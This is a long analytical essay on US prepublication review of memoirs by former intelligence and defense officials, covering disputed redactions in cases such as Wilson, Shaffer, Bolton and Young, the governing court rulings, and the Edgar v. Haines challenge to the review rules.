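Faster review does not stop reviewers from cutting harmless passages. Authors make four complaints about such cuts. Some object that reviewers remove facts the government has never confirmed, even if they have already appeared in newspapers. Some say the facts removed are classified but should not be. Others accuse an agency of cutting passages to avoid embarrassment, or of treating its critics more harshly than its defenders.

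These complaints accuse reviewers of different things. Leaked information stays classified, so a reviewer who cuts an unconfirmed newspaper story from a memoir may be following the rules. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, so cutting a passage only because it is embarrassing breaks the rules. A viewpoint-based redaction removes a passage because of the opinion or criticism it expresses, rather than to protect a secret.

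### Public facts that the government has not confirmed

An author can support this complaint by citing published sources for the deleted material. Richard Immerman, a historian and former ODNI official, cited a public source for every fact that the CIA wanted removed from his history of the agency. According to *Edgar et al v. Coats et al*, some of those facts had appeared in government publications, including the CIA's. ODNI passed on demands that he delete citations to newspaper articles, many passages on the CIA's use of drones, and words expressing judgments that he considered essential to his conclusions. Many of the cuts concerned events after he had left government.

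Immerman eventually published about 80 percent of the material, some of it reworded. Either the first reviewers cut far too much or the agencies were willing to bargain, as the CIA was when it dropped half of its 339 demands for cuts to Marchetti's book. The figure is not evidence of the reviewers' motives, because a cautious reviewer who flagged every mention of drones would produce the same result as an official protecting the agency's reputation.

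The agencies reply that a former insider can confirm a rumor by writing about it. Suppose newspapers report that the CIA flies drones from a base in a friendly country, whose government tolerates the base as long as nobody in Washington admits to it. That government can deny a story based on unnamed officials much more easily than a memoir by the CIA officer who ran the base, even if she cites the newspaper for every detail.

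This is a good argument for cutting her book, but it applies poorly to Melvin Goodman's 2017 memoir. Goodman, a former CIA analyst, said he had lacked access to CIA information since 1986 and knew about drone strikes only from press accounts, which he cited. The agency still demanded that he drop the subject. A writer without inside knowledge gives readers no new information about drone strikes by repeating press accounts.

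Reviewers have also treated drones inconsistently. The CIA's board let Henry Crumpton describe the Predator drone program in his 2012 book, as Rebecca H. noted, but a year later the agency cut drone passages from Immerman's book. The board evidently did not bar every author from writing about drones, though the two men may have covered different years and details. Many of the passages Immerman and Goodman lost would have been allowed under the board's older practice of letting an author cite an open source as a "fig leaf."

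The CIA also benefits from taking different positions on whether a former officer's book confirms the information in it. In public-records lawsuits the agency says the book confirms nothing, while in prepublication review it treats the book as dangerous confirmation. The positions are compatible, because a book can convince a foreign spy without binding the government. But together they let the agency cut a fact from one officer's memoir after allowing another officer to publish it.

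By refusing to confirm when a former officer worked for it, an agency can keep her from writing about most of her career. In 2003, officials leaked to reporters that Valerie Wilson worked for the CIA. The agency later forbade her to publish anything about her possible service before 2002, and the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the ban in *Wilson v. CIA* (2009).

### Combinations of harmless facts

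Agencies also defend cutting harmless-looking facts by arguing that a reader could learn more by combining them. An officer might write that she studied Georgian in 2009, lived near a famous cathedral and flew home one March for a colleague's funeral. A foreign intelligence service with airline records and visa files could use those details to identify her among foreign residents, and then look up everyone she met.

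The danger in such cases is real, but the argument can justify almost any cut, and authors cannot test it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government argued in the lawsuit over Anthony Shaffer's Afghanistan memoir that linking open-source facts to the redacted passages could itself be classified. This has some logic, because a list matching each redaction to a newspaper article would reveal what was removed. But the Defense Department also requires authors who appeal to supply exact citations showing that a fact is officially public, so the evidence an author needs could itself be classified.

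The argument that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined is weakest when all the facts are already in print, because a foreign intelligence service can combine them without the book. A reviewer who relies on this argument should be able to tell someone with a clearance what the other facts are and what further connection they would reveal. The argument also gives little support for cutting an author's judgments, unless a judgment discloses a fact. For example, a retired officer who writes that the agency's best informant in a country was unreliable discloses that the agency had an informant there.

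Hedley, the former chairman of the CIA's review board, wrote that the board had to be able to state the harm to national security before it recommended going to court. This requirement is a useful check, but it applies only to the few disputes that the agency expects to litigate, and most authors give up long before that point.

### Facts that did not need to be classified

It is harder to prove that a passage was overclassified than to prove that its contents were already public. Someone other than the author who knows the secret context has to read the passage and conclude that publishing it would do no harm. Shaffer's *Operation Dark Heart* comes closest to an exception, because outsiders have been able to see some of what reviewers removed.

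After the Army cleared the book, the DIA consulted the NSA and others and demanded about 250 redactions. The publisher had already printed it. The Defense Department spent nearly $50,000 to buy and destroy the first printing, according to Truthout's *CIA Demands Cuts in Book About 9/11 and Terror Fight*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report. Some copies had already gone out, so readers could compare them with the censored edition.

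Some of the cuts removed plainly harmless information. According to the complaint in *Edgar*, the DIA removed the name and abbreviation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps and the fact that "sig int" means signals intelligence. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2010) added that the agency had cut Shaffer's explanation that he took his cover name from a character in a John Wayne film. But the article also found that some of the redactions clearly protected sensitive ways of gathering intelligence.

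The NSA treated a friendly author similarly. Thomas Reed Willemain, a former NSA employee and contractor, published a memoir in 2017 partly to counter the agency's bad image in the press and in fiction. He complained that NSA reviewers had cut "obvious and apparent" facts, including one the agency had declassified in a court filing. The NSA had little to gain by weakening a book that defended it, so the cuts more likely came from caution or carelessness than from a wish to protect its reputation.

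Broader evidence suggests that officials classify too much. Carol Haave, then a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that perhaps half of classified information did not need its classification, though this was an impression rather than a count. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which hears appeals when agencies refuse to declassify documents, has released at least some of the withheld material in most of the documents it has ruled on. But most of those documents are old, and people appeal when they expect to win. Nobody seems to have measured how often unnecessary classification leads to a cut in a manuscript.

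The reviewer may not be at fault in these cases. Hedley insisted that review was not a declassification process, so a reviewer who finds a classified fact in a manuscript normally has to cut it, even if he thinks the decision to classify it was silly. Replacing him with a more lenient reviewer would change little until someone with authority declassified the fact.

### Cuts said to spare embarrassment

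Authors who say an agency cut a passage to avoid embarrassment are making a claim about its motive. Good evidence would be an internal message, testimony from a reviewer, or a cut that no secret could plausibly explain, but authors rarely have any of these.

Mark Fallon, the former Navy investigator who had opposed the torture of prisoners, thought that at least some of the 113 cuts to his book protected the CIA from embarrassment. Some of the cut material had appeared in unclassified congressional reports, and some consisted of news articles he cited. Fallon never challenged the cuts, so no reviewer had to defend them. Goodman believed that every change the CIA demanded to his 2017 memoir was meant to spare the agency embarrassment. The CIA gave him no written explanation, and he removed all the passages after a meeting with the reviewer changed nothing.

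Former officials reasonably suspect that some redactions protect reputations, but a passage can be both embarrassing and secret. For example, a reviewer who cuts the name of a country that let the CIA run a secret prison protects a foreign government that was promised silence. The cut also makes the agency's conduct harder to investigate, but the executive order on classification does not require officials to release a secret just because it is embarrassing.

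In his next manuscript, Goodman left out public information about Gina Haspel, then the CIA's director, to avoid conflict and delay. A reviewer might not have objected to the information. Counts of redactions don't include omissions like this, which writers make before review.

The DIA also wanted Shaffer to delete references to his meeting with Philip Zelikow, the executive director of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. Shaffer has long said that he told Zelikow about Able Danger, a military data-mining program that he believed had identified one of the hijackers beforehand. The Washington Times wrote that deleting the references to the meeting had "a whiff of politics". It is difficult to see how mentioning the meeting would have exposed a source or a method, though details of the program may have been classified.

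Mark Esper, President Trump's defense secretary until November 2020, made similar accusations against his old department when he sued it in November 2021 over cuts to his memoir, *A Sacred Oath*. Esper said reviewers had asked him not to quote Trump and others in meetings, describe his conversations with Trump, or use certain verbs or nouns when describing historical events. He dropped the suit early in 2022, after the department withdrew most of its objections, and published the book that May.

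A president's remarks about a foreign leader can be classified, so some of these requests may have been justified. A political motive also seems less likely because the department was by then working for President Biden, who had little reason to protect Trump's reputation. But the reviewers gave way soon after Esper went to court, which they should not have done if they believed that most of those passages endangered the country. A retired sergeant with the same complaint would probably have had to accept the cuts.

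### The order to delete Zachary Young's manuscript

A dispute from the summer of 2026 concerns an entire book. In 2025, Zachary Young, a Navy veteran and former CIA officer, won a defamation case against CNN over a report implying that he profited illegally from helping people leave Afghanistan. He and a co-author then planned a memoir, *American Spy*, with HarperCollins.

The CIA's Author Review Office told Young and the publisher to delete everything about the book, according to *CIA Demands Navy Vet Delete Entire Manuscript* (Fondacaro, 2026), an article on NewsBusters, a conservative site that campaigns against media bias. Young also said the agency had told him to burn his paper copies, according to *Navy veteran who beat CNN in court* (Flood, 2026), a Fox News article. Young says that the CIA has refused to identify a single classified passage, and that it is acting out of embarrassment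 because its own press office had confirmed his past employment to a CNN reporter. He later alleged that the agency had sent him contradictory letters (Fondacaro, 2026, *CIA Issues Contradictory Letters Shooting Down CNN Defamation Tell-All Book*).

A June 26 letter from Alexander Haas, a Justice Department official, supports part of this. Haas wrote that Young had failed to get authorization and had been instructed to delete all copies of his "unapproved manuscript". Fox News, which obtained the letter, reported that Haas also raised the possibility of civil suits, a referral for criminal prosecution and a constructive trust over Young's earnings. Young said that HarperCollins then put the book on hold.

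The government told Young to delete the manuscript, but the letter does not show why. Haas warned against publishing without giving the government "the opportunity to review the manuscript", and Fondacaro said the CIA scolded Young in its letter for writing it before getting approval. The government may therefore be objecting mainly to the process he followed. Young says he cooperated from the start, and it is unclear whether reviewers had read the whole text when they gave the order.

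If they had read it, the order would be hard to reconcile with the passage-by-passage reply that Directive 711 requires. The best defense of the order would be that the CIA still considers Young's employment classified, as it did Wilson's early career. But that would not explain why he could not publish the parts about the trial, much of which the public had already been able to follow, including on CNN.

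The CIA has faced at least one similar accusation. A commenter on SpyTalk, an intelligence newsletter, wrote that reviewers had told another author, Jerry Watson, to remove all classified material without identifying it. This is thin evidence, but the complaint is specific enough for a court to check.

### Critics and defenders

Proving unequal treatment would ideally take two manuscripts that disclosed the same facts, differed only in their opinion of the agency, and went to the same reviewers at about the same time. The two books that people usually compare fall well short of this.

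Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent, argued in *The Black Banners* (2011) that the CIA had pushed aside experienced interrogators like him in favor of brutal methods. The CIA demanded heavy cuts, and the book was published with many passages blacked out. *CIA Demands Heavy Cuts in Former FBI Agent's Memoir* (Moughty, 2011), which summarizes a *New York Times* report, states that some of the cut passages described episodes already on the public record. Jose Rodriguez, the former head of the CIA's clandestine service, defended the same interrogations in *Hard Measures* (2012), which received far less scrutiny, according to The Intercept, citing the *Washington Post*.

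The two books differed in ways that may partly explain the contrast, though it is still suspicious. Soufan had questioned prisoners himself and described particular interrogations, while Rodriguez wrote as a senior manager. Soufan's text also reached the CIA from the FBI, whereas Rodriguez was dealing with an agency whose rules he knew well. Rodriguez answered the accusation of favoritism in Fox News' *An internal review of CIA spy memoirs*, writing that reviewers had correctly found his "final" manuscript harmless. His emphasis on "final" suggests that he had changed earlier drafts. Even if reviewers objected equally to both manuscripts, an author who refused to rewrite the disputed passages could end up with more redactions than one who agreed.

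In 2020 Soufan's publisher released a new edition that restored text the CIA had blacked out in 2011. The restoration shows that the government no longer saw a need to hide the text. But the Senate had published a long report on the interrogation program in the meantime, so the cuts may still have been proper when they were made.

In 2012 the CIA opened an internal inquiry into whether its reviewers were suppressing criticism. The *Washington Post* attributed the inquiry to growing concern among intelligence officers that review favored agency loyalists, especially former executives. The investigators could presumably read the uncut drafts, so they would have had far better evidence than outsiders have. The plaintiffs in *Edgar* wrote in 2019 that the agency had never released or described the findings.

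Thomas Waters, a former CIA employee, said that the agency cleared almost all of his memoir in September 2004 but objected to substantial parts of the same manuscript in February 2006. The Federation of American Scientists thought his lawsuit reflected a general tightening at the agency. Mark Zaid, a lawyer for several former officers, said in Publishers Weekly's *Are Spy Books Spooking the CIA* (2006) that attitudes had changed after Porter Goss became director in late 2004. The CIA's Publications Review Board pointed out that it was receiving more books about operations by former operations officers, which would also lead to more cuts. A lawyer in one dispute told United Press International that the agency was using classification to get around the rule against suppressing material that was merely embarrassing.

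If Waters described his case accurately, it is good evidence that a clearance decision depended on who was running the agency. It is not evidence that the agency punished critics, since a stricter policy would have affected friendly authors too. Willemain's experience and Leon Panetta's long dispute over a memoir that praised the CIA suggest that reviewers cut favorable books too. Goodman, whose books have repeatedly criticized the agency, usually got a fairly quick answer.

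Nearly all of these accounts come from authors who were angry about their treatment. Authors with no complaint have little reason to write about the review, and loyal ones may keep quiet even when reviewers cut a great deal. Outsiders usually cannot read the missing passages or learn the agency's reasons. The cases show that reviewers make many unnecessary cuts, but they are much weaker evidence that agencies routinely cut passages because they are critical.

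No published study seems to have compared how reviewers treated the same facts in different manuscripts, although the government could carry one out. An inspector general with the right clearances could compare the original drafts of several books on one program and check whether reviewers let some authors publish facts that they cut from others' drafts. The inspector could also give different reviewers two versions of an invented chapter with the same facts, one praising an operation and the other condemning it. If reviewers cut more facts from the hostile version, that would be strong evidence of bias.

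### The two reviews of John Bolton's memoir

Among these disputes, only Bolton's includes an account from the official who reviewed the book. Bolton left as President Trump's national security adviser in September 2019 and wrote *The Room Where It Happened*, a very hostile portrait of Trump, for a reported $2 million advance. He sent the manuscript to his publisher on December 30 and to the National Security Council (NSC) for review at around the same time, according to Zetter's *John Bolton Indictment Provides Interesting Details About Hack of His AOL Account*.

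Ellen Knight, a career official on loan from the National Archives, led the review. She found significant amounts of classified information in the first draft, and Bolton revised it with her over the next four months. On April 27, 2020, she concluded that the manuscript no longer contained classified information and told him so. The White House did not send him the written clearance that his agreements required.

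Michael Ellis, a political appointee who had recently become the NSC's senior director for intelligence, began a second review of Bolton's book in early May. He finished on June 9 and reported that it still contained classified information. By then Bolton had decided to publish. According to PBS's *Former Trump adviser John Bolton indicted over handling of classified information*, his lawyers have said he did so because an NSC official had told him the manuscript was clear.

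The government sued Bolton on June 16, a week before publication, and asked for an order to stop the book. Judge Royce Lamberth refused on June 20. More than 200,000 copies had already shipped and many newsrooms had the text, so an order could no longer have kept its contents secret. But after reading classified statements from government officials, Lamberth thought Bolton had probably disclosed classified information. He also thought Bolton should have gone to court for permission instead of publishing without written clearance.

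Knight's account became public in September, in a letter from her lawyer that reached the court. She said that Ellis had no experience of prepublication review and was trained in classification only after he had finished his review. She thought he had made a basic mistake by treating the book like a government document. For example, the record of a president's call with a foreign leader may be classified as a whole, but a private author's two-sentence description of the call may contain nothing secret.

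In January 2020, while the Senate was trying Trump over his dealings with Ukraine, Bolton's lawyer asked for a quick decision on the chapter about Ukraine. According to Knight's account in the letter, White House lawyers told her to hold off on responding. She also said that government lawyers pressed her over several days to sign a statement supporting the lawsuit, and that after she refused, she did not get the permanent NSC job she had expected.

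Knight's account is the best public evidence that officials have used review to hold back a critical book. She was a careful reviewer who had read every page, knew the secrets involved and had already made Bolton remove a great deal. Her account has limits, because her lawyer wrote it and nobody cross-examined her. Lamberth's opinion is some evidence against it, but he formed that opinion in a few days, three months before he could have read her letter. The book could have contained some classified information even if the White House delayed it for political reasons.

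In January 2021 Lamberth allowed Bolton to seek evidence that the second review had been conducted in bad faith. Biden's Justice Department dropped the suit in June, so no court decided whether Knight or Ellis had been right. Bolton kept his earnings but, according to Courthouse News, agreed to hand over material that might contain classified information, including drafts of the book.

### Whether Bolton's conviction concerns his book

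On December 4, 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced Bolton to six months in prison in a separate criminal case. ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026) reported that he must begin the sentence on February 8, 2027. Prosecutors had charged him with 18 counts of keeping or passing on national defense information. He pleaded guilty in June to one count of keeping it, which resolved the other counts, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor, John R. Bolton II, Pleads Guilty*.

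Bolton had used personal accounts to send his wife and daughter diary-like notes from his time in the White House, and a hacker linked to Iran later broke into his email. The notes were apparently raw material for the memoir. But the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help, pointed out that, according to the indictment, none of the classified information in the charges ended up in the book. Two unnamed sources told the Miami Herald that the plea deal also included no allegation of wrongdoing over the book.

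The conviction therefore does not show that Ellis was right. According to the indictment, the NSC found a lot of classified information in the manuscript, but this was in the draft that Bolton submitted, and Knight had found the same thing. The case also does not look like a simple reprisal for the memoir. Investigators began work before Trump returned to office, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026), and Bolton admitted in court that he had "erred seriously".

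The book still affected the outcome. Prosecutors told the judge that Bolton had abused his access to secrets for personal gain, citing the memoir. In his plea, he agreed to pay $2.25 million, roughly what he had earned from the book. That is about what he would have lost if the government had won its 2020 lawsuit, although no court has ruled that the published book contained a secret.

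## Suing over a particular redaction

An author who disputes a redaction can challenge it in federal district court, normally after losing her last appeal inside the agency. The judge decides whether the agency properly classified the passage. If it did, the redaction stands, even if the passage would have been useful to readers.

### From complaint to ruling

Valerie Wilson, a former CIA officer, and her publisher, Simon & Schuster, sued in May 2007, asking the court to declare that the CIA had violated the First Amendment by forbidding her to mention any service before 2002, and to stop the agency from enforcing the ban. Having the publisher as a co-plaintiff can help, because the government may argue that an author who has sold her rights can no longer sue. The government made this argument twice against Anthony Shaffer, whose Afghanistan memoir the Defense Intelligence Agency had censored,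 and the court did not finally reject it until 2012, more than a year after he sued.

The agency answers with declarations, which are sworn statements from officials explaining why the information is classified. It files some publicly and others in secret, for only the judge to read. In Shaffer's case the government gave the judge the whole book, the redacted version and a secret explanation for each cut. The judge usually rules without a trial. The author may submit evidence too, such as published sources, but she has to argue against reasons she has not seen.

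An author can also ask the agency to declassify the information and, if it refuses, appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. In Wilson's case, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, left open whether an author must try this before suing.

### How closely the judge looks

Courts usually apply the test from *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Ralph McGehee, a former CIA officer, had written an article accusing the agency of deceiving the world about the war in El Salvador and citing earlier examples from Iran, Vietnam, Chile and Indonesia. After four days, the CIA told him that parts of it were classified Secret. *The Nation* magazine published the article without those parts, and McGehee sued.

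Judge Patricia Wald wrote that judges should decide for themselves whether the classification was proper, while deferring to "reasoned and detailed" explanations from the CIA. The agency must justify a cut with "reasonable specificity" and show a logical connection between the deleted words and its reasons for classifying them. If it doesn't, the judge may not presume that officials acted properly. Haynsworth had allowed that presumption in his 1975 ruling on Marchetti's book. Wald required more justification because McGehee already had the information and wanted to publish it, which gave him a stronger free-speech claim than someone requesting a government record.

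Suppose the CIA cuts the name of a hotel from a memoir. Its declaration should fail if it merely repeats the legal definition of Secret, but would probably pass if it explained that an informant met CIA officers at the hotel and that the local police could find him in its old guest lists. The judge can see how the name could lead to harm, but has little way of knowing whether the police would ever look. The test therefore makes it easier to catch an inadequate explanation than an exaggerated one. McGehee lost his own case after the court accepted "plausible scenarios" of diplomatic damage, while acknowledging that the risks were not certain.

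The judge also may not weigh the harm against the public's interest in the information. Wald regretted this in a separate statement. She thought judges would find this weighing very hard and had no authority to do it, but that some part of government should.

*McGehee* is more helpful to authors whose disputed passages are not classified. The court stated that the government may not censor unclassified material, by contract or otherwise. A former soldier could cite this statement against the Defense Department's claim that it may cut unclassified facts that pose a risk to national security, though McGehee's case did not test that power. The court also left open whether the lowest classification level, Confidential, justifies censorship. Later rulings have given this question little weight because they treat an author as having no right to publish any properly classified information.

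### Why the author's lawyer may never see the passage

Danny Stillman managed intelligence programs at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and visited China nine times in the 1990s. He submitted a book on China's nuclear weapons program in January 2000, and that October the government refused to clear any of it. After he sued in June 2001, his lawyer, Mark Zaid, asked to read the disputed passages. The government refused, saying Zaid had no "need to know" their contents. A district judge held that this refusal violated Stillman's First Amendment rights and ordered a background check on Zaid. The government found Zaid trustworthy but still appealed the ruling.

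In *Stillman v. CIA* (2003), the D.C. Circuit reversed the judge's order without deciding whether an author has a right to a lawyer who can read the text. It reasoned that judges should not answer constitutional questions unnecessarily, so the judge should first read the manuscript, the government's declarations and anything the author has filed, and try to settle the matter alone. If the judge cannot, the next step is to decide whether the need for the lawyer's help outweighs the intrusion on national security. If the judge then orders access, the government can appeal again.

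Under this procedure, a judge who has read only one side's secret evidence may not realize what is missing. For example, a lawyer who had read a disputed page on a Chinese test site might know of an unclassified government report with the same details. The best argument for the rule is that every additional reader adds some risk, but that risk was small in Zaid's case because the government had just vetted him.

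Authors can make up for some of this if they remember what they wrote. Shaffer could not, because he had no access to his original text. He also asked the court for a secure computer on which to discuss it, but did not get one. When the Pentagon's review office asked for exact page references for facts he said were public, he replied that he could no longer recall everything it had removed. The judge in *Shaffer v. Defense Intelligence Agency et al* (2015) could decide the case from the secret material, so she never considered whether he or his lawyers should see it.

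### When a published fact is still secret

An agency cannot censor a classified fact that it has officially acknowledged, but the test for acknowledgment is strict. In Wilson's case, the Second Circuit required that the earlier release match what the author wants to publish and be as specific, and that the fact have become public through "an official and documented disclosure". The CIA had acknowledged that Wilson worked for it from January 2002, but this did not match a claim that she had worked there in 1995.

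Wilson seemed to have better evidence. In February 2006 the CIA's retirement office had sent her a letter by ordinary mail, with no classification markings, listing 20 years of service from November 1985. In January 2007 Jay Inslee, a congressman trying to get her an early pension, put the letter in the *Congressional Record* with her permission, and anyone can read it there.

The court held that the CIA had still not disclosed her dates of service. Wilson already knew them and had promised to keep classified information secret, so the CIA did not disclose them by sending her the letter. Inslee made the letter public, but neither a member of Congress nor a retired officer can acknowledge a fact on the CIA's behalf. Wilson argued that the agency's carelessness had caused the publication, but its reviewers had told her that the dates were classified before she gave Inslee permission to publish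 the letter.

The judges then found that the CIA still had a good reason to keep the dates secret. They accepted, partly on secret evidence, that the dates would help readers of her memoir identify intelligence sources and methods. For example, a foreign intelligence service that knew she had joined the CIA by a certain year could infer that her apparent job that year was a cover and investigate the people she met through it. The court also thought that the letter left a little doubt about her career, and that the CIA was entitled to preserve that doubt.

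Judge Robert Katzmann agreed that Wilson had to lose but thought the CIA's position "blinks reality". In its declarations, the agency described the damage that would result if the CIA itself confirmed her dates of service. Wilson only wanted to publish a memoir, and courts had long held that former officers' memoirs are not official confirmation. Katzmann found no explanation of what her book would add to an already public letter. The majority answered that she could not benefit from a disclosure she had allowed, which is fair but does not identify any further harm. The majority also thought the secret declarations justified the ban, but Katzmann had read them too, so his objection is hard to dismiss.

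Simon & Schuster published the book in October 2007 with the censored lines blacked out and an afterword by the reporter Laura Rozen, who described Wilson's early career from interviews and public sources. Wilson could not confirm Rozen's account.

### Who has to go to court

The U.S. Supreme Court assumed in *Snepp* that the CIA would have to seek an injunction, a court order against publication, if it and an author could not agree on changes. In practice, authors have usually had to sue. McGehee, Stillman, Wilson, Shaffer and Mark Esper all did. So did Nada Bakos, a former CIA officer who complained that 14 consecutive pages had been blacked out, according to Task & Purpose's *The CIA Officer Who Tracked Down Zarqawi Is Suing The Agency*. The government has mostly sued people who skipped review, like Snepp, or ignored its answer, like "Ishmael Jones".

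The government did seek orders to stop Marchetti and Bolton before their work came out. Bolton's case is closer to what the Supreme Court described because he had gone through review, but the government sued only once he had decided to publish without written clearance. An agency has no reason to sue an author who obeys a refusal and waits, because it already has what an injunction would give it.

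An agency may have to prove more when it asks for a court order than when the author sues. Wald wrote in a footnote to *McGehee* that the CIA would bear "a much heavier burden" if it sought an order. Judge George MacKinnon, who otherwise mostly agreed with her, saw no essential difference between the two kinds of case. He compared enforcing a secrecy agreement to stopping copyright infringement. If Wald was right, an agency is better off refusing clearance and leaving the author to sue.

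### What authors have won

Nobody seems to have published an overall success rate for these lawsuits. In the best-documented cases, authors got more text back from the agencies after suing than they did from judges.

| Author | Lawsuit to last main ruling | What the government released after the author sued | What the judge's ruling secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGehee | 1981 to 1983 | Nothing reported | Nothing |
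| Stillman | June 2001 to 2007 | Most of the book | Nothing; 23 passages stayed secret |
| Wilson | May 2007 to November 2009 | Nothing reported | Nothing |
| Shaffer | December 2010 to March 2015 | 198 of 433 censored passages | The right to use his 2006 testimony |
| Esper | November 2021 to early 2022 | Most of the disputed text | He dropped the suit before a ruling |

Of the authors in these cases, only Shaffer won a ruling, and he won only in part. In 2012, while the suit was pending, he asked for a new review so that he could publish a foreign edition. The Pentagon cleared 198 of the 433 passages it had censored, saying they had since been declassified. Shaffer agreed to reword 73 others and delete 139, which left 23 in dispute.

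Some of those 23 repeated testimony Shaffer had prepared for a public congressional hearing in 2006. The Pentagon insisted that it had never cleared the testimony. In March 2013 he pointed the government to online copies of the testimony and the hearing transcript. The government did not concede the point until August 2014, after he and Zaid had named the official who handed him the cleared copy. Judge Rosemary Collyer criticized the government for its "blinkered approach" and for wasting time. But she upheld every other remaining cut and considered it irrelevant that uncensored copies of the book might be on sale online.

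Courts can do even less about slow reviews. Stillman had also complained of unreasonable delay, but in *Stillman v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2007) the district court dismissed that claim because the agencies had by then responded. An agency can therefore avoid a ruling on its delay by responding while the case is pending, though the response is still useful to an author who mainly wants an answer. Richard Lawless, a former CIA officer and Pentagon official, sued the Defense Department in October 2021 over his book on nuclear proliferation, according to ClearanceJobs' *Former CIA Operations Officer Says DoD Prepublication Review Taking Too Long* (2021).

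Many authors cannot afford the legal fees. Collyer allowed Shaffer to claim his fees for the part he won, but Bailey notes that a winning author may recover nothing if the court finds that the government's position was "substantially justified". An agency that concedes before any judgment may also avoid paying. A four-year lawsuit could easily cost more than an ordinary memoir earns, and an op-ed would lose its value long before the ruling.

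Authors still sue over redactions. In July 2025 a veteran sued the Defense Department, claiming it had cut so much from the manuscript of *Three Faces of War* that the book was unfit to publish, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Macmasters v. Department of Defense*. It is unclear whether a judge has ruled on those cuts.

A judge may demand more from the government when the dispute is not about classified passages. In May 2026, Judge Cathy Seibel temporarily barred West Point from requiring civilian professors to get approval for outside speaking engagements that mention their affiliation. According to Bloomberg Law's *West Point Faculty Speech Restrictions Paused by Federal Judge* (2026), she found that the academy had not shown that the harms it cited were real "rather than post-hoc rationalizations". The judges in *McGehee* had asked only for reasons that were rational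 and plausible.

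## Edgar v. Haines, the challenge to the whole system

On April 2, 2019, five former officials sued to challenge the rules of prepublication review themselves, rather than the deletion of particular passages. Timothy Edgar and Richard Immerman had worked at ODNI, Melvin Goodman at the CIA, and Mark Fallon for the Navy's criminal investigators. Anuradha Bhagwati had served in the Marine Corps. The Knight Institute and the ACLU represented them. The suit drew on records that the two groups had requested from the government between 2016 and 2018, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's web page on the case, *Edgar v. Haines*. The defendants were the heads of ODNI, the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Department. The case was originally called Edgar v. Coats and was renamed when Avril Haines became Director of National Intelligence.

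### Why the plaintiffs attacked the rules as written

Every plaintiff except Bhagwati had put at least one book through review and been dissatisfied. The plaintiffs asked the court to declare the four agencies' rules unconstitutional and bar their enforcement, but did not ask it to restore any deleted passages. Their suit was a facial challenge, which contests a rule as written. Valerie Wilson's suit over her dates of service was an as-applied challenge, the more common kind, in which an author contests an agency's handling of one text.

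As-applied suits over review are expensive and rare, and they often become moot before an appeals court can rule, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Reply to Brief in Opposition for Petitioners* (2022) pointed out. They also can't help when review deters former officials from writing at all, because there is no redaction to challenge. Edgar said that the delay and uncertainty of review had dissuaded him from writing some pieces, and Fallon had turned down offers to write op-eds.

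Facial challenges are hard to win because the challenger must usually show that a rule is invalid in all its applications. Free-speech cases have a somewhat easier test, called overbreadth, under which a court can strike down a rule if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. If the CIA made its retirees submit everything they wrote, a court would probably strike down the rule, because it would properly cover a memoir about recruiting informants but also thousands of letters about potholes and school boards. A rule covering all writing about intelligence is harder to challenge, because much more of the writing it covers could contain a secret.

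Judges are also wary of facial challenges because these cases may require them to decide a constitutional question before it is necessary and with few facts.

The plaintiffs accepted that some prepublication review is lawful. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2019) describes what a lawful system would need. It would cover only people entrusted with the most closely held secrets, and only writing reasonably likely to contain those secrets. Reviewers would have little discretion, face strict deadlines and explain each decision. Authors would have clear notice of what to submit and prompt access to a court. This position was reasonable, but it weakened the plaintiffs' challenge because it meant accepting that the existing rules had many legitimate applications, which a judge would weigh against the bad ones.

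The plaintiffs made four complaints under the First Amendment. They said the rules covered too much writing and too many people, including some who had never had access to SCI. They also said that the standards for cutting text were so loose that reviewers could remove facts that were already public or would do no harm, and that no agency had a binding deadline.

The plaintiffs made a separate claim under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which requires laws to be clear enough for people to know what they must do and for officials to apply them consistently. They objected to phrases such as "relates to", "subjects of significant concern" and "might be based upon", which they said left former employees unsure what the rules required.

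### Whether the plaintiffs could sue at all

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a real injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. The government argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they were not contesting any current decision and could only guess at how agencies would treat their future work.

Judge George Hazel of the District Court for the District of Maryland disagreed in *Edgar v. Coats* in April 2020. He accepted that the rules had a chilling effect, deterring people from lawful speech. The plaintiffs had avoided subjects and accepted cuts they thought wrong, and he found it plausible that other reasonable people would do the same. The government replied that review benefits authors because it protects them from punishment for revealing secrets. Hazel called this argument "peculiar" and noted that such a benefit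 would not stop the rules from discouraging speech.

He was less impressed by two other grounds for standing. The plaintiffs had compared review to a licensing scheme, which anyone subject to it may challenge. Hazel answered that a newspaper or a theater has no dealings with the government over its speech until the government regulates it, whereas the plaintiffs had agreed to review in return for jobs and access to secrets. He also thought the threat of punishment was an awkward basis for this suit, because the plaintiffs did not want to do anything the rules forbade and were willing to comply with clearer rules.

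The Fourth Circuit agreed in June 2021 that the plaintiffs could sue. Niemeyer wrote for a unanimous three-judge panel that courts relax the requirements for standing in free-speech cases because even a risk of punishment can silence people. The test was whether the rules would deter "a person of ordinary firmness". He also rejected the argument that the suit was premature, because the plaintiffs were already censoring themselves. They could even challenge the NSA's rules, although none of them had worked there. The district court had allowed that challenge because ODNI once sent Edgar's book to the NSA.

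That was a gain for authors. Former officials in the Fourth Circuit can ask a judge whether the rules are lawful before an agency cuts a manuscript, and without breaking the rules and risking their royalties.

### The district court's low threshold

Hazel ruled that the plaintiffs had standing to sue but dismissed their case before they could gather evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation.

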